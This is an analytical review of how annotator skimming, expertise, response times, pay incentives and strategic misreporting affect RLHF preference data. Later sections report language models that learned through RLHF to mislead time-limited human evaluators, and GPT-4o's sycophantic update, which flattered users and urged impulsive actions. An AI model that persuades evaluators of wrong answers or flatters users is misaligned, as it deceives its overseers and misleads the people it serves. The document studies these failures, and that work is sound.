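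But the result doesn't show that skimming is harmless. When one answer is obviously better, people can read little and still agree, which would hide any harm from careless skimming on difficult pairs. The researchers had also removed the 1.9% of trials in which people looked at fewer than 10% of the words, which probably included the worst cases of skimming. Two people will also agree if they both miss the same error near the end of an answer. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers, which would test understanding more directly than a mouse record does.

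### Expert and ordinary annotators

MultiPref, one of the datasets Huang and colleagues used to test weighting, can be used to compare people with and without subject knowledge. Two ordinary annotators and two experts judged every pair, and the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts with ordinary annotators on the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed with each other and both ordinary annotators did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so a graduate degree is far from enough to determine which answer is better.

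Two identical groups of annotators could produce these figures, so they don't show that experts judge differently. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, has a 65% chance of choosing the more popular answer, a 15% chance of choosing the other and a 20% chance of calling a tie. Two people from the same group would then disagree on about 52% of pairs. When the two people in each group agreed with each other, the groups would give different labels 23% of the time and choose opposite winners 8% of the time. Splitting annotators into two random groups would show how much of the gap is due to chance. But only two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of answers, which is too few to make the same comparison among experts alone or non-experts alone.

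Jha's results from using three language models as judges are better evidence of a real difference. Each model agreed with the ordinary annotators 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. Jha first thought noisier expert labels explained this, but withdrew the explanation because the gap was smallest for the most consistent judge. Developers may have trained these models on ordinary annotators' preferences, or some ordinary annotators may have consulted language models, but nobody has tested either idea.

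Agreement with a language model doesn't show which group was right, and Jha did not train reward models on the two sets of labels. Both groups ranked the six language models that wrote the answers in the same order, but this is only mildly reassuring for training because a reward model learns from individual pairs, not from the ranking.

Expertise ought to matter most when the better response depends on a fact that ordinary annotators can't easily check. A developer could test this by selecting pairs with a known factual error and comparing how often experts and ordinary annotators catch it. There is no obvious reason to pay people with graduate degrees to choose between two friendly replies.

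### Attentive annotators trust confident answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed that people can pay attention and still make a systematic error. As an attention check, annotators were sometimes shown an answer to a different prompt, and they rated it below the other answer over 97% of the time.

The researchers then instructed language models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. One group of annotators marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples of each kind. Annotators missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They also judged the cautious answers to contain more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

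The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their labels are not a neutral standard. But if the result holds, annotators who all trust confident language will pass any attention check, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to reward confidence.

Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At a given quality rating, people rated answers from Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, as more assertive than answers from Cohere's models. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Training one model with and without preference data would be a better test.

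Fact-checking tools are a more promising remedy than a stricter attention check. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later saw gains from search tools, which is consistent with this, although they did not measure assertiveness. A developer could also write gold questions in which the wrong answer sounds more confident. These would identify the annotators most easily misled by tone and show the others what to look for.

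### Vetting annotators by reasoning ability

*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing annotators' reasoning before they start. Ten people with university degrees took a 20-question rationality test, then judged whether GPT-4 had answered 25 similar questions correctly. In a second round, high scorers repeated 92% of their judgments, compared with 45% for low scorers. High scorers disagreed with the answer key 8% of the time, compared with 34% for low scorers.

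Ten people are far too few to justify a hiring policy, and one doctoral student wrote the whole answer key. Each judgment was either "correct" or "incorrect", so someone flipping a coin would repeat about 50% of them. Oddly, the low scorers repeated fewer. The paper describes the groups in one place as legal experts and members of the general population, but its method section describes sorting people by test score. If the legal experts tended to score higher, their legal training could explain the difference.

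Even a larger study of this design would show little about preference annotation, because people who are good at reasoning questions will be good at marking answers to them. Participants did not judge which of two answers was kinder, clearer or more useful, and a person who struggles with logic puzzles may judge those qualities well.

A reasoning test also excludes people with low scores from all judging, whereas someone who misread the instructions can reread them. Alsagheer and colleagues warn that drawing annotators from a narrow population may fit models to that population's worldview, and a cutoff on reasoning scores could narrow the pool further. A developer who finds such a test useful could use it only to assign annotators to tasks in logic, law or mathematics, where a mistake in reasoning makes the judgment wrong, and leave everyone eligible for other tasks.

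## Does a fast answer mean a poor one?

Researchers often exclude people who answer too quickly, as Ali and colleagues did, partly because response time is very easy to record. They usually assume that a quick answer shows carelessness, but people also answer quickly when they find one option plainly better, and then a fast label is more trustworthy than a slow one. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, slower participants gave somewhat less stable answers, which fits this second explanation.

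### How speed relates to accuracy

Psychologists often model choices and response times together with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero and drifts toward the better answer at a rate $v$, the gap between the two answers' scores, while random noise pushes it up and down. The annotator chooses the better answer if the tally reaches $+a$ first and the worse one if it reaches $-a$. The boundary $a$ represents caution, since an annotator with a higher boundary waits for more evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the standard formulas:

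$$P(\text{better answer}) = \sigma(2av), \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With $a = 0.5$, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. More generally, $2a$ is equivalent to the rationality parameter $\beta$, so a less cautious annotator follows the scores less closely. The table gives results for a clear pair and a close one, with time in arbitrary units.

| Annotator | Score gap $v$ | Chooses the better answer | Mean time |
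|---|---|---|---|
| Careful ($a = 0.5$) | 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Careful ($a = 0.5$) | 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 |
| Hurried ($a = 0.25$) | 2 | 73% | 0.06 |
| Hurried ($a = 0.25$) | 0.2 | 52% | 0.06 |

The careful annotator is faster and more accurate on the clear pair. Time pressure, modeled as a lower boundary, makes the annotator faster but less accurate. A developer who sees only the times can't tell whether a fast answer came from a clear pair or from time pressure. A mean time of 0.06 could come from a hurried annotator who is right 73% of the time, or from a careful one judging a pair with a gap of about 8.7, who is right more than 99.9% of the time.

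In this model, hurrying produces only random error. It weakens the preference for the better answer but never reverses it. Real annotators under pressure may instead all take the same shortcut, so the model is likely to understate the damage time pressure can do.

### What a speed cutoff removes

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, in the drift-diffusion model, choice and response time are independent if the pair and the annotator's caution stay the same. Under the model, an annotator's fastest answers to a given pair are therefore as accurate as the slowest. A speed cutoff can then improve the labels only by changing the mix of pairs or annotators, and it may make that mix worse.

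Suppose every annotator is careful, and half of all judgments are on clear pairs with a gap of 2 and half on close pairs with a gap of 0.2. Removing judgments faster than 0.1 time units would discard about 31% of those on clear pairs and 23% of those on close pairs. The discarded judgments would be right 74% of the time and the remaining ones 71%, so the cutoff would make the data slightly less accurate.

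If every pair instead has a gap of 2 and half the judgments come from hurried annotators, the same cutoff removes 85% of the hurried judgments and 31% of the careful ones, which raises accuracy from 81% to 85%. But the developer still loses 58% of the labels. With 100 initial labels on one pair, the better answer's lead would fall from 7.7 standard errors to 6.5.

Combining speed with accuracy does separate caution from clarity. If an annotator gets a share $p$ of similar gold questions right and takes a mean time $t$ to decide, the two formulas give

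$$a^2 = \frac{t\,\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{2(2p-1)}$$

For a mean time of 0.058 and an accuracy of 73%, the formula gives a boundary of 0.25. With the same mean time and an accuracy of 99.98%, it gives 0.5. The gold questions must be hard enough that careful people sometimes get them wrong, because the formula doesn't work for anyone with a perfect score.

Reading time makes response times harder to interpret. The formulas describe only the time spent deciding, and researchers usually add a fixed amount for taking in the options. A fixed amount may be reasonable for two pictures, but Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that in language tasks the amount may depend on the text. An average pair in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data has about a thousand words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Differences in length and reading speed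 could easily hide differences in decision time.

### Learning from response times

Some researchers keep the fast answers and use the times to estimate how strong each preference is. Dividing one formula by the other shows why this could work. If we count a choice of the better answer as $+1$ and a choice of the other as $-1$, then

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{\tanh(av)}{(a/v)\tanh(av)} = \frac{v}{a}$$

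The times are most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. With $a = 0.5$, annotators choose the better answer 98.2% of the time when the gap is 4 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8. It would take many labels to tell the two gaps apart by counting votes, but the mean time falls from 0.12 to 0.06, which is much easier to detect.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used this ratio in an algorithm that tries to find a person's favorite option in a limited amount of that person's time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to three datasets of real people's food choices, then simulated choices and response times from the fitted models. Adding response times reduced mistakes in all three.

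Their ratio requires averages over repeated judgments of the same pair, but most preference datasets have only one or a few judgments per pair. Sawarni and colleagues therefore predict the mean time for each pair from its content. With $a$ set to 1, the simplest approach would fit the gap $r$ by minimizing $(Y - r\,\hat{t}\,)^2$, where $Y$ is the choice and $\hat{t}$ is the predicted mean time. An error in the predicted time then causes an error in the estimated gap. If the true gap is 2 and the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimated gap is 1.82.

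Their method corrects for this with the observed time $T$ and a rough first estimate of the gap, $\rho$:

$$\big(Y - (T - \hat{t}\,)\,\rho - r\,\hat{t}\,\big)^2$$

When the predicted time is too long, the observed times are shorter on average, and the middle term adds back roughly what the last term wrongly subtracts. If the first estimate in the same example is 1.8, the final estimate is 1.98.

Echenique and colleagues use response times to find the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer A, with a gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4. B is better on average, by 0.5, but A gets about 52% of the votes. The difference in strength shows up in the response times. With $a = 0.5$, a vote for B takes 0.16 on average and a vote for A takes 0.23. Discarding the fastest answers would therefore remove a larger share of B's votes than of A's,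 including votes from some of the people with the strongest preferences.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes models trained to predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones. In simulations, adding response times raised the accuracy of a small language model, GPT-2, from 69% to 88% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 93% to 91% for people like them.

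These four papers use very different amounts of real human data, and none uses response times from people comparing chatbot answers.

| Paper | Task | Source of choices and times | Effect of adding times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Choosing foods | Simulated from models fitted to real people | Fewer mistakes in finding the favorite option |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Comparing AI-generated images | Simulated | Smaller errors in estimated scores |
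| Echenique and colleagues | Money now or more money later | 98 real people | Error in the average preference fell from about 6.5 to 3.6 degrees |
| Sun and colleagues | Gambles over which food to receive | 42 real people | Accuracy for new people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% |

Sawarni and colleagues used images from a real collection of about 500,000, but they simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, treating an existing reward model's scores as the truth. The experiment shows that their method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but it did not test whether they do.

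The two results with real response times are more persuasive, though the tasks are simple. In the money study, each option was just an amount and a delay, so nobody had to read two long answers, check a fact or interpret an instruction. In the food study, the gain shrank to 2.4 percentage points when the model was given four example choices instead of 16.

The methods also treat fast answers as a sign of strong preference, which is a mistake if some annotators are merely hurrying. Echenique and colleagues assume that everybody has the same boundary, but acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators or over time, for example if someone tires during a session. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable on crowdsourcing platforms, where people's focus varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out inattentive responses. So the methods may need a screen for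 attention to make good use of response times.

### ResponseRank's test on chatbot answers

*ResponseRank* tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons of language model answers that recorded how long annotators took. To avoid comparing a fast reader with a slow one, the method groups comparisons by annotator, or by another feature such as text length, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to predict larger score gaps for comparisons ranked as faster.

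For a fast comparison with predicted gap $s_1$ and a slower one with gap $s_2$, training maximizes

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

Each gap is the chosen answer's score minus the other's. The second fraction is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the slower comparison. The first fraction is largest when $s_1$ is well above both $s_2$ and zero. Together they train the reward model to score the chosen answer higher in both comparisons, and by a wider margin in the faster one. The method uses only the order of the response times, so one very long pause has little effect.

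In simulations, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of an ordinary reward model with 61 to 83% as much data. The researchers generated choices and times in three ways, including with the drift-diffusion model, and gave each group of comparisons its own speed. Performance fell when they shuffled the times, which confirms that the times contained useful information. The benefit was smallest with the drift-diffusion data, where the times were noisiest.

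On MultiPref, response time performed poorly as a sign of preference strength. The researchers trained each version of the reward model 30 times and tested it on held-out MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench 2, a separate reward-model benchmark. They also ranked comparisons by two other signs of strength. Ranking by whether the annotator had called the preference clear or slight added 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, which could easily be chance. Ranking by agreement among the four people who judged each pair added 3.0 points, and with this signal the method matched an ordinary reward model using about 30% fewer pairs.

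The researchers suggest that the MultiPref task hid any link between response time and strength of preference. Besides choosing an answer, annotators rated how strongly they preferred it, compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and wrote justifications, so the recorded time may largely reflect this extra work. That is plausible, but nobody has yet repeated the test with a simpler task. Carelessness could also explain the result. If some fast answers were clear preferences and others were careless clicks, the two would tend to cancel out. Reversing the ranking, so that slow answers counted as strong preferences, would show whether carelessness was the more common cause of fast answers.

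Agreement between annotators was the better guide to how clear a pair is, but it requires several labels per pair and is weak evidence of whether a particular annotator rushed. It can also be high because everyone used the same shortcut.

The 3.0-point gain was for reward models, not language models trained with them. The researchers also trained policies in simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual cheetah run, using the true difference in reward to rank the comparisons. Results generally improved, but with five runs each, many of the differences could have been due to chance.

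### What happens when evaluators run out of time

Recorded response times can't show how time pressure affects judgment, because people who answer quickly differ in other ways from people who answer slowly. Measuring the effect requires an experiment that imposes a time limit.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which evaluators did one of two tasks under a time limit. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a language model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. The researchers compared the same people's judgments of models before and after RLHF.

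| Task and reward used in training | Wrong judgments, before and after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

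The models became more convincing without becoming noticeably more accurate. On the questions, evaluators did only slightly better than chance even before RLHF. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators used all three minutes they were allowed, so the time limit did constrain them. On the programs, they used about nine of their ten minutes.

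In one case the error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying cannot cause that. The errors were systematic because the arguments led people toward the wrong answer.

However, the study had no group without a time limit, so it doesn't show how much of the damage the limit caused. Wen and colleagues trained one of the reward models on judgments that people had made without time limits, and evaluators' errors increased most with that model. Labeling without time limits was evidently not enough on its own to prevent the problem.

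A later re-examination casts doubt on how the models became misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut each passage so short that too little text remained to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the passage. Neither they nor the models being trained had a good way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

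Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, restoring the full passages and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned to do little better than guessing. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

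The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything. If so, the reward model represents an annotator who had no time to open the passage, and the rerun suggests that feedback is far more useful when the judge can consult the source. But the rerun also restored the text for the language model, so we can't separate the two effects. Having no access to the passage is also a much more extreme case than skimming it.

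*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) provides more direct evidence on time. It reports an experiment that varied how much time people had and when they could use a language model. Participants with sufficient time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. The effect was statistically clear but modest, and time accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores that other factors left unexplained.

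Help from a language model did not make up for a lack of time. Among people with sufficient time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, while those without access scored 44.3%, although the researchers advise caution about these small differences. Participants were not choosing between two chatbot answers, so the effect may differ in size for preference pairs. The researchers did not train a model on the participants' judgments.

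### Excluding rushed judgments or allowing more time

A developer who suspects that annotators are hurrying can discard the fast judgments or remove the reason to hurry. Discarding them wastes labels the developer has paid for, including some of the clearest, and does nothing to relieve any pressure on the annotators who remain.

Extra time also costs money, but the drift-diffusion model suggests that it can be worth paying for. On a pair with a gap of 2, a careful judgment takes 3.3 times as long as a hurried one and is right 88% of the time. For about the same amount, a developer could take the majority of three hurried judgments, which would be right 82% of the time. The hurried option also means paying three annotators, rather than one, to read both answers. The careful judgment's advantage would be larger if the hurried annotators used the same shortcut, because the majority would then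 repeat the same mistake.

A developer who wants to measure disagreement still needs several judgments per pair, but the calculation supports giving each annotator enough time, even if that means using fewer annotators.

More time helps only if annotators use it. Someone who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to hurry even without a deadline. Paying by the hour removes that reason but rewards people for working slowly, so the developer still needs gold questions to check the quality of the work. A long response time doesn't prove that an annotator was careful, since they may have left the page open while doing something else.

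None of these experiments compared hourly pay with a speed cutoff. A developer could randomly assign annotators to be paid per comparison or per hour, with the same total budget. It could then train one reward model on the hourly labels, one on all the per-comparison labels, and one on the per-comparison labels that remain after a speed cutoff. Testing the models on questions where the longer or more confident answer is wrong would show whether extra time reduces systematic error as well as random error.

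Once a developer has collected the data, they can no longer give annotators more time. The safest speed cutoff is then based on how long the answers take to read, rather than how long it takes to decide between them. Someone who chooses between two answers totaling 700 words after ten seconds has had time to read about 40 words. That can be enough if one answer is in the wrong language, so a single fast judgment is only weak evidence that the annotator isn't reading. An annotator who chooses this quickly on nearly every pair, including pairs where the deciding fact comes near the end, is almost certainly not reading the answers.

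## Does a stake in the outcome distort judgments?

Nearly every annotator has some stake in the work, even if it is only the fee. Annotators may also want a particular product to win, want the model to share their values, or be the person an answer benefits or flatters. Developers can observe some of these stakes more easily than others, and only some make a judgment unusable.

| Stake | Can the developer observe it? | Does it disqualify the annotator? |
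|---|---|---|
| Earning money for each task | Yes, because the developer sets the pay | No, but the pay should reward care |
| Wanting a particular product to win | Sometimes, for example through employment | Yes, in comparisons that involve the product |
| Wanting the model to favor one's own values | Rarely | No, unless the annotator misreports |
| Being the user whom the answer serves or flatters | Yes, because the user wrote the prompt | Not on whether the answer pleased them, but often on whether it was true or wise |

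### Paying annotators to be careful

An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison gains nothing from either answer winning, so this kind of pay tends to produce careless labels rather than labels that favor one side. A developer can't remove this financial stake without asking people to work for free, but it can change what it pays them for.

Economists study such arrangements with a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work whose quality it can't observe directly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply the model to annotation in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The company first announces a contract with a base payment and a bonus for anyone who does well enough on gold questions mixed in with the ordinary ones. The annotator then chooses how much effort to make, weighing the expected pay against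 the trouble of reading carefully.

In their own experiment, the researchers paid annotators £1 for nine comparisons, plus £0.50 for answering both gold questions correctly. Someone who clicks at random has a one-in-four chance of winning the bonus, so answering both correctly earns 37.5 pence more on average, or about 4 pence per comparison. An annotator who thinks only of the money will click at random if that extra pay doesn't make up for the effort of reading carefully. If the bonus required five correct gold answers, the difference would be 48 pence.

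More gold questions make the test more accurate, but annotators can adjust their effort in response. Suppose the bonus requires 80 correct answers out of 100, and an annotator gets 95% right when careful. That person could click at random on one pair in six and still win the bonus about 99% of the time. The company can raise the pass mark, but then careful annotators will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the company's loss from not observing effort shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 divides that expression by about 2.4. If annotators' effort did not respond to the test, errors in awarding the bonus would shrink exponentially as $n$ grows.

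In the experiment, 90 people on Prolific chose the safer of two answers in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold questions, for which a reward model gave one answer a probability near 1. For half of the participants, the gold questions looked like all the others. The rest saw them with an added line telling them which option to pick. In the first group, people who got both gold questions right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for people who missed at least one. In the second group, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

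The ordinary-looking questions separated better annotators from worse ones slightly more effectively, but the gaps differ by only 4 points in a small sample. The wording may explain part of the difference. The researchers picked the instructed option at random, so in one question people had to select a reply explaining how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media. Someone who read both replies closely but skipped the added line would have failed. Everybody could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that a bonus makes people more careful. It also examined labels rather than trained models.

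A bonus for matching an answer key gives annotators a new stake in guessing what the company wants. That does little harm if the answer is clear, and Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using only questions with near-certain answers. On matters of taste, the same bonus could turn random error into systematic error. The key also has to be right. If one answer in ten were wrong, a careful annotator would miss a two-question bonus 19% of the time. The researchers suggest using a reward model to propose the questions and experts to check them.

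### When annotators or developers favor a product

An annotator might work for a company whose model is in the comparison, own its shares or be a fan. Such an annotator is the clearest example of the judge Rawls wanted to exclude, one who stands to gain from the verdict. A developer can ask annotators where they work and sometimes verify the answer, but has no record to check for loyalty to a company.

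Studies of public leaderboards, where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, have found that votes from people with a stake in the outcome can change the rankings even when they are a minority, and that filters are only partly effective. Close rankings are the easiest to change. Suppose ordinary visitors split evenly between two chatbots, but 5% of all votes come from people who always back the same one. That chatbot gets 52.5% of the votes, and collecting more votes won't remove the error because it is systematic. Votes from one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, are also distributed as a preference dataset, so biased votes could affect reward models as well as rankings.

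Developers also have a stake in the outcome, and they can bias the data even if every annotator is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) considers what happens when someone with an interest in the result decides which annotator judges which answer. In its example, Alice is more likely than Bob to call answers about health unsafe, and the reverse is true for answers about politics. Giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one will tend to produce more "unsafe" labels than the opposite assignment, although each person does the same amount of work.

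The researchers simulated such assignments with real judgments of chatbot safety and trained a scoring model on each set of labels. In one test, the share of new answers the model flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher than with neutral assignments. In three others it was 5 to 9 points higher, though the statistical evidence was weak in two of them. In a separate task about road hazards, making some assignments by a rule that ignores past judgments reduced the effect. No test of the annotators would have revealed the problem, because they all judged truthfully.

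### Steering a model toward one's own values

Screening can't exclude annotators for wanting a model to reflect their values, because almost everyone wants that, and people the model affects may deserve a say. The problem arises when annotators report preferences they don't have in order to gain influence.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if an annotator can never gain by reporting falsely, whatever the other annotators do. One of its examples shows how a method can fail to be strategyproof. In a version with named features, one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A has some of each, while answer B is more detailed but cold. The developer picks the answer with the higher total value.

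| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first annotator | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second annotator | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value the first annotator reports when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The false report makes B win, so the first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50. In preference pairs, an annotator would make such a false report by choosing the colder answer whenever two answers differ only in warmth.

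Exaggeration works here because the method adds up reported values. Prioritizing the worst-off annotator instead doesn't solve the problem, because annotators can then gain by pretending to be badly off. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one existing method of each kind can be manipulated.

In the worst case, one annotator who exaggerates can eliminate almost all of the benefit. Suppose 99 annotators each value answer A at 0.1 and answer B at 0, and the highest value anyone can report is 10. Another annotator values A at 0 and B at 0.01, but claims to value B at 10. The reported totals are 9.9 for A and 10 for B, so the developer picks B, and the true total benefit is 0.01 instead of 9.9.

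This example works only if honest preferences are very mild and the method estimates each person's values separately. An ordinary reward model pools the labels, so one annotator in a hundred supplies about 1% of them and can do no more than choose the same way every time. That could still matter on a rare topic that few others judge.

Screening for consistency would make the problem worse, because annotators who exaggerate their preferences look the most reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator whose true scores for two answers differ by 0.1 picks the preferred answer only 52% of the time, while one who pretends the difference is 10 picks it almost every time.

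Pooling the labels doesn't remove the incentive either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that pooling can work like a Borda count, an election in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose five annotators each compare every pair of answers A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. If the two supporters of B falsely claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 and B comes first with 7.

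A still beats each rival by three votes to two in a direct comparison. One remedy the paper suggests, a rule that always picks such an option, would prevent this particular lie from working.

No acceptable voting rule can prevent people from ever gaining by lying. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if an election can have at least three winners, the only rule that voters can never manipulate is one that always follows the same voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this result to show that, with $k$ annotators, a fully strategyproof method may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit. With a hundred annotators, for instance, the method might pick an answer worth 1 to one person and nothing to the rest, when another answer is worth almost 1 to all of them.

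Their remedy still leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, then takes the median of those values rather than the average. If five annotators value warmth at −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, both the median and the average are 2. If the last annotator claims 100, the average jumps to 21 but the median stays at 2. That annotator could change the median only by claiming a value below 2, which would lower it rather than raise it. To allow for errors in these estimates, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favorable values consistent with the data.

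The estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons each annotator judges. The method needs a lot of data. One part of the bound on its error grows with $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of annotators, so keeping that part constant while doubling $k$ takes four times as many labels from each person, or eight times as many in total. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 annotators each supplied far too few labels to estimate how much a person values dozens of features.

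The method also assumes that the model can change each feature without affecting the others, which fails if, for example, adding detail makes an answer longer. A median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If 51 annotators value warmth at 1 and 49 value it at −4, the median is 1 and the average is −1.45, so the method would favor warmth even though the total harm exceeds the total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their method approaches the best possible result as the numbers of annotators and labels increase, but that requires the median to approach the average, which it does not do when preferences are this lopsided. The paper is purely theoretical, with no experiments on people or language models.

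### How people behave when they know they are training an AI

People may be less calculating than the theory assumes. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals changed their behavior so that it would make fair ones, whether or not they could benefit themselves.

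*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes two such experiments. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. In the first experiment, which recruited 217 people, those training an AI rejected more low offers ($3 or less) than a control group did, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. In the second, which recruited 339, the difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and it was about the same whether participants expected to meet the AI later or knew that only others would.

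Only one randomly chosen round counted, and it paid 5% of the winnings, so rejecting a $3 offer cost participants at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. The participants training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder in every round, so some of them may have acted more fairly because they felt watched. The researchers didn't tell them how the AI would learn from their choices.

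When Treiman and colleagues invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept up their changed behavior. Telling annotators to answer as they normally would may therefore not undo the change.

In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. They could have made money by accepting unfair offers, both immediately and by teaching the AI to accept them. Participants rejected unfair offers instead, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they relied more on intuition than calculation. This is some evidence against the theoretical assumption that annotators are self-interested, although larger sums might change people's behavior.

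The changed answers are misleading if the developer wants to know how people play the game. But if the question is how an AI ought to divide money, people who think about the AI's effect on others may be giving better answers. Similarly, an annotator who knows that a chatbot will talk to millions of people might choose the reply that suits most of them over the one they personally prefer.

People sometimes use such influence to do harm. Treiman and colleagues recall that in 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. All the ultimatum experiments measured people's choices, so they don't show how a model trained on those choices would behave.

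### Users who reward flattery

Users who rate answers to their own questions have an obvious stake. Even their honest ratings can distort the data, since they may prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began reversing it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

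OpenAI's usual checks had mostly missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account from OpenAI, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before future releases.

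In this case, feedback affected a trained model, but the effect of the thumbs-up data alone is unclear. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and neither account reports a version trained without the user ratings.

Later research supports the idea that users reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more inclined to trust the model and use it again. But these answers also made people less willing to repair conflicts with others. Users' ratings therefore did not reflect an effect that might matter a good deal to the people around them.

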